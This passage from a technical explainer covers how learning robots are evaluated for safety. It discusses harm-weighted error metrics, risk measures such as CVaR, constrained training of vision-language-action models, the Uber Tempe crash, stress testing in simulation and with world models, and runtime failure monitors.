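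It is much harder to apply to a vision-language-action model. Retraining changes nearly all of the model's movements slightly, so the new version soon receives camera images that the old one never recorded. The makers would have to show that none of these differences matters, which may take as much testing as evaluating the new version from scratch.

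## How can errors be weighted by the harm they do?

Testers can count a robot's errors only after someone has decided which errors matter and how much. *Learning robots interacting with humans* approaches this decision through ethics. In a duty-based theory, some acts are wrong even if they have good results. A carer, for example, has a duty not to injure the person in her care, so people have to know whether a robot's error could injure somebody to judge whether it would breach that duty. In a consequence-based theory, only results matter, so people have to know what each error would lead to. Nobody can apply either theory using only a count of errors.

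A training procedure that minimises total error uses only the number of errors, not the harm each one does. Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini compared the result to "a night in which all cows are black", a phrase the philosopher Hegel used to mock a theory that erased all differences.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve

The three researchers borrowed their remedy from radiology. A radiologist can miss a tumour or report one that isn't there, and hospitals measure the two mistakes separately. Sensitivity is the share of real tumours that the radiologist reports, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that the radiologist correctly clears. For the home robot's person detector, with the bar meaning "given that",

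sensitivity = P(f(x) = person | y = person)

specificity = P(f(x) = nobody | y = nobody)

Most detectors calculate a score for each image and report a person if the score is above a threshold. With a lower threshold, the detector misses fewer people but stops the arm more often when no one is there. Engineers plot the sensitivity at every threshold against the false alarm rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. The plot is a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, named after the radar receivers that engineers first used it to assess during the Second World War. A detector that always reports a person sits in the top right corner of the plot, and one that never does sits in the bottom left. Better detectors have curves that come closer to the top left corner.

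Suppose the makers can run one detector at two thresholds, again with invented numbers:

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| Specificity | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Missed people per week | 1 | 0.1 |
| Needless stops per week | 9.5 | 95 |
| All errors per week | 10.5 | 95.1 |
| Harm per week, if a miss costs 99 stops | 108.5 units | 104.9 units |
| Harm per week, if a miss costs 999 stops | 1,008.5 units | 194.9 units |

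Setting B does less harm than setting A whenever a missed person is worse than 95 needless stops, because moving from A to B avoids 0.9 missed people a week and adds 85.5 needless stops (85.5 / 0.9 = 95). At the 99 units assumed earlier, B does slightly less harm. If the arm always carried a boiling kettle, B would do about a fifth as much harm as A. Anyone who compared only error rates would choose A in both cases, since B makes nine times as many errors.

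This break-even point depends on the household. If the woman gets used to the robot and is within its reach during 200 movements a week, B avoids 3.6 misses but makes 72 extra stops, so it is better if a miss is worse than 20 stops. The ROC curve stays the same as long as the detector recognises her equally well. A manufacturer can therefore measure one curve for all its customers, but the best point on it will differ between homes.

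About two thirds of setting B's alarms are false, even though its specificity is 90%. Each week it has 950 chances to raise a false alarm and only 50 to raise a correct one, and it raises 95 false alarms and 49.9 correct ones. People easily confuse specificity with precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct.

Developers often reduce the curve to the area under it, which equals the probability that a random image with a person scores higher than a random image without one. The area reflects performance at every threshold, including many that no robot maker would use, so a detector with a larger area may still be worse near setting B. The curve also gives every miss the same weight, whether the detector misses a hand in the path of a kettle or a sleeve at the edge of the arm's reach.

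### Building the costs into training

The complaint about total error was already partly out of date in 2008. The statistician Leo Breiman and his colleagues had described decision trees with a separate penalty for each kind of mistake in 1984, and the computer scientist Charles Elkan had set out a general theory of cost-sensitive learning in 2001. One simple method is to weight the examples. If missing a person does 99 times as much harm as a needless stop, the training procedure counts every image of a person 99 times. Minimising the weighted total error is then the same as minimising the expected harm, provided the training images resemble those the robot encounters in use. Developers can also give individual images their own weights, such as 999 for a hand near a kettle.

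The complaint still applies to developers who leave all the weights equal, and to much imitation learning, where training typically penalises any difference between the robot's movement and the demonstrator's. A 2 cm deviation above an empty table gets the same penalty as one beside the woman's face. Developers could weight the second more heavily, but somebody would first have to mark the moments in the demonstrations when a deviation would be more harmful.

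Makers who don't want to assign a weight to a missed person can limit the miss rate instead. In Neyman–Pearson classification, they look for the detector that causes the fewest needless stops while keeping its miss rate below a chosen limit. Suppose the limit is 1%. The makers collect 1,000 independent new images of people within reach and set the threshold so that the detector misses four of them. The chance that its true miss rate is above 1% is then about 3%. With only 300 images, they would have to set the threshold low enough to miss nobody, and the robot would stop more often for coats.

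A limit suits duty-based ethics better than a weight does, because the makers consider convenience only after they have met the limit. But choosing the limit still means trading safety against convenience. If a company could switch from setting A to setting B and decides not to, it has treated a missed person as no worse than 95 needless stops, even if nobody there did the calculation.

### Averages that hide disasters

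Expected harm is an average, so it can be low even when there is a small chance of disaster. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) asks whether passengers would be happy to hear that their self-driving car does not crash on average. Judging a car by its worst possible outcome doesn't work either, because the only way to rule out a crash is not to drive.

They recommend a class of measures between these extremes. The best known is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost in the worst few per cent of cases. For a random cost Z and a fraction α,

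CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_τ(Z) dτ

VaR_τ(Z), the value at risk, is the smallest amount that the cost exceeds with a probability of at most τ. Three invented robots show the difference, with α = 5%:

| Robot | Harm per day | Average | Chance of more than 500 units | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 units every day | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Fast | 1,000 units on one day in 100, otherwise none | 10 | 1% | 200 |
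| Reckless | 100,000 units on one day in 100, otherwise none | 1,000 | 1% | 20,000 |

The slow and fast robots have the same average. The fast and reckless ones have the same chance of exceeding 500 units, so a rule that limited only this chance would treat them alike. Majumdar and Pavone consider such rules suitable for yes-or-no events such as a collision, but not when severity varies. Banking regulators moved away from a similar rule in 2014, when the Basel Committee replaced value at risk with CVaR in its market risk guidelines.

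Majumdar and Pavone justify their class of measures by imagining a Robot Certification Agency that makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible damage. They propose six axioms for a sensible deposit. One is that the deposit for two robots together should never exceed the sum of their separate deposits, because one robot may make up for the other's failure. Another removes this discount if the robots' costs rise and fall together. This matters for a company with the same policy in 10,000 homes, because a bad update could affect all of them at once.

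The sixth axiom is harder to accept ethically. It requires equal deposits whenever two robots have the same distribution of costs, whoever bears them. A robot that endangers its owner would need the same deposit as one that endangers a neighbour to the same degree, although only the owner agreed to live with it. The agency also has to express every cost in money, including a broken wrist. CVaR also has a practical weakness, because it depends on the rarest cases. If the fast robot's bad day doesn't fall within a trial, the CVaR calculated from that trial is zero.

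### Training policies under safety limits

A vision-language-action model that turns images directly into movements has no alarm threshold for the makers to adjust. They can train it by reinforcement learning with two scores, a reward for doing the task and a cost for unsafe events. The training then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

expected total cost ≤ d

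Researchers call this set-up a constrained Markov decision process. Developers choose the budget d, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a version with a separate budget for each kind of cost. The usual procedure subtracts λ × cost from the reward and adjusts λ automatically, raising it while the policy is over budget and lowering it while the policy is under budget.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to vision-language-action models in *SafeVLA*. They defined safety requirements, provoked many kinds of unsafe behaviour, and then trained the models under those constraints. According to a summary of the paper on the website Papernotes, the training reduced the score for safety violations by 83.58% and slightly improved task performance. However, the tests took place in a simulated environment built for the purpose, and the score was defined for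 that environment.

The budget applies to the average, so a policy can stay within it and still behave like the fast robot in the table. *VLSA* (2025) also objects that such training treats safety as a soft goal and sets no hard limit on what the robot does in use. The training itself is risky too, since a robot that learns by trial and error has to try some unsafe actions. *SafeDojo* (2026) tries to reduce this risk by using a learned video model to predict the safety costs of actions.

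Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, replace the average with a question about each situation, whether the robot can still avoid harm from there. Let ℓ be a safety margin that is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it has broken a safety rule. Leaving out a factor that discounts the distant future, the value of a situation s is

V(s) = the largest value, over all policies, of the smallest margin ℓ that the robot will ever reach from s

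Suppose the arm is swinging a kettle towards the woman's hand, which is 20 cm away, and the arm needs 30 cm to stop. The kettle hasn't touched her yet, but V is already negative if the arm cannot steer around her. During training, a second network estimates V. Where this network estimates that the robot's intended action is safe, the policy learns only to do the task, and elsewhere the policy learns only to return to safety.

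Tayal and Nambi report that their method had 57% less safety cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 0.13 higher, averaged over five test environments. They claim no guarantee, because the second network is itself trained and can be wrong. The method also still uses average cost, pushing harder towards safety when the average cost per run exceeds a budget.

The margin can also depend on weights chosen by hand. In the two simplest navigation tests, an image-and-language model answers five questions about each camera frame, and Tayal and Nambi weight the answers. The questions cover closeness to an obstacle (weight 5), contact with it (5), movement towards it (4), room to manoeuvre (3) and how well hidden the obstacle is (2), but not whether it is a person or a chair.

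Measuring harm in robot tests involves similar choices. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, checked existing simulated tasks for events such as excessive force, too much tilt in a carried object and other objects knocked out of place. Fifteen policies completed over 90% of the tabletop tasks, yet 18–28% of their runs broke at least one safety rule. Fan and colleagues also wanted to separate slight violations from serious ones. They scored each by how far it went beyond the limit:

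severity = (measured value − limit) / (severe value − limit), but never more than 1

With a limit of 200 newtons and a severe value of 400, a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and one of 500 newtons scores 1. Scoring by severity changed how the models compared. OpenVLA-7B had the lowest share of runs that succeeded unsafely (10.8%), partly because many of its unsafe runs failed, but it had the third-worst severity score.

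The scores can be compared within one kind of hazard but not between kinds. Pushing a bystander object 10 mm also scores 1, but Fan and colleagues state that equal scores do not mean equal harm. They based the force limits on ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work alongside people. The simulated scenes contain no people, so these limits are only a stand-in for human injury.

### The Tempe crash

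On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how a measure against false alarms delayed the car's response.

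Uber's test car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane. Uber had not designed the software to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, although its test car operators had occasionally encountered people doing so during about 50,000 trips along the route.

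The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, but it then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the software was meant to check the hazard while the human operator took over, but it did not alert her, and she had been streaming a television show on her phone. When the second was over, the software still did not brake hard, because Uber had programmed it to do so only if that could prevent the collision altogether.

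A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the delay alone made a fairly small difference. The car was about 22 metres away when the software recognised the emergency. Uber had capped braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. Braking at once within those limits would have reduced the impact speed to about 35 mph. With the 20 m/s³ cap on the rate of increase that Uber adopted after the crash, braking at once would have reduced it to about 23 mph.

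The failure to recognise her earlier mattered more. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as one of the contributing factors.

The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking might be reasonable in a system under development. It objected to combining this with a design that would not brake when braking could only soften a crash, especially as Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. These choices made sense only if the operator would usually deal with a missed hazard before it did much harm. But earlier research had found that people monitor a machine less carefully when it seldom fails, so a missed hazard was more harmful than Uber had assumed.

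Uber removed the suppression after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms. This is only weak evidence that the suppression had been unnecessary, because by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph and had changed other parts of the software.

### False alarms can do harm too

Uber's fear of false alarms was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for nothing can cause a crash behind it. If the home robot stops needlessly, it may leave a pan burning on the stove in an empty kitchen. Suppose this happens in one needless stop out of 100 and does 99 units of harm. The average harm from a needless stop then nearly doubles, to 1.98 units, and setting B is better only if missing a person does more than about 188 units of harm. If missing a person does 99 units of harm, setting A is now clearly better.

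False alarms can also lead people to disable the protection. Setting B stops the arm for no reason about 14 times a day. If the woman gets annoyed and switches the detector off for 2% of the arm's movements, the robot will miss her about 1.1 times a week, slightly more often than with setting A. The makers therefore have to find out how people react to the alarms before they can say which setting is safer.

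### Whose costs, and whose errors?

Some people will refuse to weigh delays against injuries at all. If 10,000 homes used setting B instead of A, each week the robots would make 855,000 more needless stops and miss people 9,000 fewer times. A strict consequentialist would add up the harm from both kinds of error under each setting and compare the totals. Critics deny that small annoyances to many people can add up to outweigh a serious injury to one, so they would choose B even if the weighted total favoured A. But they still need a way to decide how much risk of injury is acceptable, because a robot that moves at all will carry some.

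Engineers have no special authority to make that decision, and the woman cannot make it for her neighbour. A public body like Majumdar and Pavone's imaginary agency could set a minimum level of caution for everyone and let owners choose a higher one. Makers would have to publish the sensitivity and specificity at each level so that the agency and the owners knew what they were choosing.

Even a well-chosen setting may protect some people much better than others. Suppose that, of the 50 movements with somebody in reach, 40 involve the woman and 10 involve her visiting grandchild. At setting A, the detector might miss the woman in 0.5% of her movements and the child in 8% of his. That is 0.2 and 0.8 misses a week, which gives the same overall sensitivity of 0.98. But the robot is 16 times as likely to miss the child in any one movement, and he is probably easier to injure. Such a gap can easily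 arise if most training images show adults, because errors on children then add little to the total error that training minimises.

The makers can apply the limit on misses to each group separately. If the detector can't tell adults from children, they have to set one threshold low enough for children and accept more needless stops for everyone. To show that the detector misses fewer than 1% of children, by the rule of three, they need to test it on about 300 independent images of children within reach of a robot arm, and it must miss none of them.

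## How can harmful errors be found before deployment?

The home robot's makers will test the detector on images of children only if someone has considered that a grandchild might visit. A robot may make millions of movements before a rare danger turns up by chance, so engineers also look for dangers deliberately. They can start from an injury and reason back to its possible causes, or have a computer search simulations for situations in which the robot fails.

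### Working back from the injury

The first approach is hazard analysis. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a widely used version called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Engineers use it to look for unsafe commands as well as broken parts, which suits learning robots because they can hurt someone even when every part is working as trained.

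The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of which part of the system commands which, and what feedback each part gets. For every command, they ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they look for reasons why the system might do any of these things. For the home robot, one chain might be:

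1. Boiling water scalds the woman.
2. This could happen if the arm swings a full kettle into her hand.
3. The arm would start that movement if the detector reported nobody.
4. The detector might report nobody if steam from the kettle hid her hand from the camera.
5. The developers never noticed this because they filmed every kettle scene with cold water, to protect the people in the pictures.

The detector's test score would not reveal the problem, because the test images contain no steam either. Once the analysts find it, the makers can add steam to the images, mount a second camera or stop the arm from carrying boiling water.

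ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers dangers that arise even when nothing has broken. Uber's test car in Tempe is an example, because its designers had not made the software expect people to cross the road outside a crosswalk. The standard sorts situations by whether they are dangerous and whether the developers know about them. Developers are supposed to reduce the known dangers by changing the design, and to search for unknown ones. But this analysis depends on what people can imagine, and an analyst who has never seen a camera lens steam up may not consider that possibility.

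### Searching for the likeliest accident

After the analysts have named a harm, a program can look for ways to bring it about in simulation. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes a method that searches for the likeliest path to a failure, and applies it to a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. For the home robot, it would work like this:

1. The engineers define a set of failures, E, such as every situation in which the moving arm touches a person.
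2. At each moment of a simulated run, a search program chooses a disturbance. It might move the woman's hand, dim the lamp or add noise to the camera image.
3. The simulator applies the disturbance, lets the robot respond, and returns the probability of that disturbance and whether a failure has occurred.
4. The search program receives a score and learns by reinforcement learning to choose disturbances that score higher.

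If s stands for the situations in a run and a for the disturbances, *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) gives the formal problem as

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ ∈ E

In practice, the score is the sum of the logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities, which is highest when the product of those probabilities is highest. A run that ends without a failure also gets a penalty, α + β f(s). According to *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023), α is a constant, and the optional term β f(s) varies the penalty among these runs. For the home robot, f could be the distance by which the arm missed the woman's hand, so the program would learn from near misses before causing a collision.

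Suppose the program finds two paths to a collision. In one, the woman suddenly flings her arm across the table, which happens in one movement in a million. In the other, the lamp is dim, her sleeve matches the tablecloth, and she reaches for a glass just as the robot's arm starts to move. If these three conditions are independent and each has a probability of 1 in 50, the second path has a probability of 1 in 125,000, which makes it eight times as likely as the first. Nothing in it looks dramatic, so a person inventing test cases could easily miss it.

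The search treats the robot as a black box, so in principle it works even for a neural network whose inner workings nobody understands. Lee also describes a variant that compares two systems by looking for paths on which one fails and the other does not. The home robot's makers could use it to check an update for new faults.

The result depends heavily on how the engineers define a failure. If any contact counts, the most likely path to failure may be that the woman bumps into a stationary arm. The most likely failure may also be harmless, unless the engineers limit E to serious harm. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) lists a tighter definition of the events of interest as future work, along with more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians.

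### Making rare failures common

The likeliest path doesn't show how often the robot will fail, because a thousand unlikely paths may together be more probable than the likeliest one. Engineers can estimate the total with importance sampling. They simulate dangerous conditions far more often than these occur in life, and then give each failure less weight to make up for it. If p(x) is the probability of situation x in ordinary use and q(x) its probability in the simulation, then after N runs

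estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that failed

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector misses the woman in 10% of the movements where the light is dim and her sleeve matches the tablecloth. Each condition holds in 1% of movements, independently of the other, so the robot makes this error once in 100,000 movements. In 10,000 ordinary simulated runs, the engineers would probably never see it. If they instead simulate each condition half the time, both hold in a quarter of the runs, and about 250 of the 10,000 runs fail. Each failure gets a weight of (0.01 × 0.01)/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.0004, so the estimated error rate is 250 × 0.0004/10,000, or one in 100,000. Without importance sampling, they would need about 25 million runs to see that many failures.

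The method can go badly wrong if the engineers guess the wrong conditions. Suppose the detector also misses the woman once in 100,000 movements in good light with a contrasting sleeve, for a reason nobody suspects. This roughly doubles the true failure rate. But only a quarter of the simulated runs have good light and a contrasting sleeve, so there is a 97.5% chance that the engineers see no such failure and report about half the true rate. If they do see one, that single run, with a weight of about 3.9, makes their estimate about 20 times too high.

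Calculating the weights also requires p(x), the frequency of each condition in customers' homes. If the engineers assume that lamps are dim in 1% of movements but the true figure is 2%, their estimate of the sleeve failures will be half what it should be, and running more simulations won't correct it.

### Predicting failures from edited photographs

These searches need a simulator that produces realistic camera images, and building one for a new room can take months. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, avoided building a simulator by editing photographs. Red teaming was originally a military practice in which one team plays the enemy to find weaknesses in a plan.

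Majumdar and colleagues studied two policies that had learned to grasp objects from over 3,000 demonstrations and succeeded about 65% of the time in familiar conditions. An image-editing model changed photographs from the start of earlier runs, for example by adding a person beside the table, and a second model discarded poor edits. The researchers then compared each policy's internal representation of the edited photographs with its representation of ordinary ones. They flagged a photograph if its representation was too far from those of ordinary photographs, and set the threshold so that about 35% of ordinary photographs were flagged, to match the normal failure rate. The predicted success rate for a change was the share of photographs edited in that way that were not flagged.

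To check the predictions, they made twelve such changes in the real room and ran over 500 trials. The predicted success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Some of this difference is noise, because each real rate came from only about 20 trials. The predicted order of the changes, from most to least damaging, was also roughly right, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 (1 would be a perfect match). The method correctly predicted that raising or lowering the table would do far more damage than having a person nearby. In the real trials, changing the table height cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made hardly any difference.

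That last result provides little evidence about safety, because the trials measured whether the robot grasped the object, not how close its arm came to the person. The method also cannot find dangers that aren't visible in a photograph. A full kettle looks the same as an empty one, but in the earlier example, the arm took longer to stop when carrying a full kettle than the robot had learned to expect.

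The predictions did help improve the robot. Majumdar and colleagues collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the lowest predicted performance. After further training, the robot's success rate in those conditions was two to seven times as high as before.

In *RoboMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) let a program choose which changes to examine. They first recorded a robot's successes and failures under some known changes, such as a different table colour, and trained a network to place situations with similar outcomes close together on a kind of map. The program then learned to move around this map towards failures, without running the robot again. They used its choices to rank changes, including ones the robot had never met, by how likely they were to make the robot fail.

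In simulation, the program compared pairs of situations, one where the robot had failed and one where it had succeeded. It rated the situation that had led to failure as the riskier one in about 81% of pairs. The language model GPT-4o, which had seen five examples, did so in 54%, and guessing would get 50%. For 21 unfamiliar changes, the program's accuracy was between 61% and 80%, depending on the task. There is much less evidence from a real arm. The program correctly ranked four objects by how likely the arm was to fail with them, but three were already familiar, so the test was whether it placed the fourth, a piece of bread, correctly. A random guess would do so one time in four.

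### Testing a robot inside a generated video

A photograph shows only the start of a run, but many accidents depend on what the robot does next. Developers can now simulate whole runs with a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras will see after each action. The policy chooses an action, the world model generates the next images, and the policy uses them to choose its next action.

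Google DeepMind's robotics team tried this with its video generator Veo in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The team trained Veo further on robot recordings and used it to test eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each run lasted eight seconds, and people judged from the video whether the robot had succeeded. The team also edited the scenes, for instance by adding a soft toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, and recreated them in a real room.

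Checked against more than 1,600 real trials, the simulator was good at comparing policies and conditions but underestimated their success rates. For the best policy, it correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce success the most, followed by a new background and then extra objects on the table. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86.

Papers on newer simulators report even higher correlations. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies in 540 real runs and obtained a correlation of 0.983. However, its world model received each policy's whole sequence of actions in advance. The policies never responded to the generated images, so errors in those images could not affect which actions they chose.

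A high correlation also doesn't mean that the predictions are accurate. It means only that the predicted and real success rates lie close to some rising straight line. *ProWorld* (2026), which did let the policy respond to the video, reports a correlation of 0.95 over 12 combinations of policy and task. Its fitted line is

predicted success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5 percentage points

According to this line, a policy that succeeds in 20% of real runs would appear to succeed in about 27%. Before the developers added recordings of failures to the training data, the same policy would have appeared to succeed in about 34%.

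Several other world models have made robots look better than they are. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks look easier, although each combination of policy and task had only five real runs. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the older models often showed an object in the gripper after the robot had failed to grasp it. The new model reduced the average error in the success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator, not real robots. An optimistic simulator is more dangerous than a pessimistic one because its users may release a robot that isn't ready.

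A world model can estimate a robot's success rate correctly and still predict the wrong failures. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a robot drops a cloth, but the world model shows it reaching for the basket. Both runs count as failures, but a developer who watched only the model's video would try to correct the wrong fault. The study compared seven world models with conventional simulators and a real humanoid. On one set of simulated two-armed tasks, the models' estimates of how often each kind of failure occurred were wrong by 16 to 34 percentage points on average.

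Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes in a simulated scene, such as moving an object slightly, that made a policy's success rate drop sharply. In 95.2% of their comparisons on the same set of tasks, the world models underestimated the change in success rate. This is a serious weakness for safety testing, because developers most need to know where a robot that usually works begins to fail.

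### Looking for harm

Most of these methods look for failed tasks, so they would miss a robot that clears the table but knocks the woman's hand on the way.

The Veo study is one of the few to look for harm and then check the results on a real robot. The team generated scenes with a hazard, such as a knife or a person close to the arm, and used a language model to keep only those where the danger depended on both the image and the instruction. When the simulated robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!", its gripper touched a person's hand. When it was told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors lying on the keyboard. The team recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes.

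This shows that a world model can reveal dangerous behaviour before anyone gets hurt. But the study gives only examples. It doesn't report what share of the predicted dangers were real, or what share of real dangers the simulator missed. A manufacturer would need the second figure to know how far to trust a search that found nothing.

In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched more systematically, using the simulated LIBERO tasks. They recorded where the arm moved in ordinary runs, placed a hazardous object there, and shifted it towards the arm's path until the robot did something unsafe. The task remained possible. Within ten steps, they found placements where six vision-language-action models behaved unsafely in 65% to 96% of runs, depending on the model. Most of the unsafe behaviour occurred while the robot was working on its task, so the unfamiliar object had not simply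 made it move aimlessly.

These percentages show how easily ordinary-looking scenes can lead to unsafe behaviour. They are not accident rates, because the search chose the worst places for the object. The study's four hazard categories cover damage to property, misuse of dangerous items, damage to the robot and harm to the surroundings. There is no separate category for injuries to people.

Another approach is to test whether the model behind a robot recognises danger. Google introduced the ASIMOV tests for this purpose in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) added scenes based on injury reports from American hospitals. In one scene, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the model must identify the likely injury, judge its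 severity and decide whether a proposed action would help.

The largest models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in about 92% of the written scenes. They did worse at judging actions, where the best score was 74%, and at recognising dangers in video. In another test, the models were given a photograph and a rule about the robot's limits, such as a maximum load, and had to point to objects it could handle safely. They broke the rule in 39% to 75% of cases. Newer models may do better. Jindal and colleagues trained a model on just 200 examples, and it broke the rule less often than any of the models they compared it with.

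One model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also misjudged the last moment at which someone could have prevented the injury in a video, by 0.75 seconds on average. A robot arm moving at half a metre per second travels about 37 cm in that time.

A good score on such tests doesn't show that a robot will act safely. A model may answer correctly that a gripper should keep away from fingers, but its movements come from training on demonstrations, which may contain no fingers near the object. The policy that touched the hand in the Veo study was built on a powerful vision-language model. The tests are more useful for ruling robots out, since a model that cannot recognise a danger is unlikely to avoid it.

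### Dangers that nobody described

All these searches start from a description of what may vary. Someone chose the twelve changes to the grasping scene, and a search that varies only lamps and sleeves cannot reveal an error caused by steam. Language models can suggest more scenes than an engineer would think of, but their suggestions may omit the same things that the people who wrote their training text overlooked.

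Simulators are also least reliable where the risk of injury is greatest. In one of the Veo videos, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another, and the team reports that contact with small objects remains difficult. Conventional simulators struggle with soft objects and people. Better training can reduce such errors. *Physical Canvas* (2026) describes a world model that covers touch as well as vision, and extra training on state information raised the average correlation between its results and real success rates from 0.60 to 0.89 over four tasks. But a simulator must also correctly model how the people around the robot behave. If the simulated woman always steps back when the arm moves, no search will find the collision that happens when a real person has stopped stepping back.

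The makers can at least estimate how much they have missed. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. That chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. Suppose the makers supervise robots in homes for 10,000 hours and record 40 kinds of dangerous situation, 12 of them only once. If customers' homes are similar to those homes, the chance of meeting a new kind in the next hour is about 12 in 10,000. If 10,000 customers each use the robot for an hour on the first day, about 12 of them will meet a kind of danger that the makers have never recorded.

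## Can a robot detect an error in time to prevent harm?

When a customer's robot encounters a danger that its makers never recorded, the last chance to prevent harm comes while the robot is working. A runtime monitor is a program that tracks the robot's operation and raises an alarm when the robot seems about to fail. The alarm helps only if the robot still has enough time to react.

Suppose the home robot's arm is moving at half a metre per second towards the woman's hand, 20 cm away. If the arm needs 5 cm to stop, the monitor must raise the alarm within the first 15 cm, which takes the arm 0.3 seconds to cover. Some monitors need longer than that for a single calculation. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, timed a vision-language model that judged from camera images whether a robot was failing. Each judgment took 2.3 seconds, during which the home robot's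 arm would travel more than a metre.

### What a monitor can watch

One sign of trouble is an unfamiliar input. FAIL-Detect, which Xu, Nguyen and colleagues published in 2025, learns what a robot's observations are like in successful runs and gives a high score to observations that would be improbable in such runs. It needs no recordings of failures. If steam fogs the home robot's camera, the score should rise even if nobody anticipated steam. But the score may also rise when the woman buys a new tablecloth, even though the tablecloth doesn't make the table harder to clear.

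Many policies use random numbers to choose their movements, so a monitor can generate several movements for the same image and compare them. If they differ widely, the policy may not have learned what to do in that situation, but they may also differ because there are two equally good ways to reach round a cup. FIPER (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines this measure with a check for unfamiliar images and needs no data from failed attempts.

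*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a system that compares a policy's plans over time. A policy usually plans more actions than it carries out before the next image arrives, so each new plan overlaps with the unused end of the old one. Sentinel samples many plans each time and measures how much the new plans disagree with the old ones where they overlap. This can reveal erratic behaviour, but a robot may also do the wrong thing steadily, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. Its tests included closing a box in simulation and tucking in a real chair.

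Sampling many plans is slow. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) measured 224 milliseconds for Sentinel's consistency check, including the policy's own calculation, which took 67 milliseconds by itself. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) reduced the time by comparing just one old plan with one new one. It combined this comparison with a check for unfamiliar activations, the numbers a neural network calculates between its input and its output. Together the two checks added only 1 to 3 milliseconds. The plan comparison worked well when the robot's movements became jerky, and the activation check tended to do better when the robot kept repeating an unsuccessful movement.

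Activations can also show failure more directly. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) found that when a vision-language-action model was failing, its activations tended to fall in the same region whatever the task. Their monitor learns to recognise this region from recordings of successful and failed runs. For the tests on a real arm, they recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. They labelled only the outcome of each run, so the training treats every moment of a failed run as part of the failure, even those before anything went wrong. Park and colleagues tried to correct this by finding the point in each failed run where the failure score rises most sharply, and training the monitor to give higher scores after that point than before it.

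A robot that falls behind schedule may also be failing. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, trained a simple linear formula to estimate from the policy's activations how much of a task remains. If a successful run lasts T seconds, the remaining share after t seconds is 1 − t/T. The monitor compares its estimate with the share that would normally remain:

score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t / average length of a successful run)

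Suppose clearing the table normally takes 20 seconds. After 15 seconds, a quarter of the job should remain. If the formula estimates that 60% remains, the score is 0.35, and the monitor raises an alarm if its threshold is below 0.35. The training uses only successful runs.

ReAP is designed to predict a failure before the robot acts. One network learns to score camera images from successful and failed runs, and another predicts how that score will change if the robot carries out its planned actions. Liu and colleagues tested whether the second network used the plan by giving it actions from a different run of the same task. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it detected and the share of successes it did not flag, fell from 76% to 67%.

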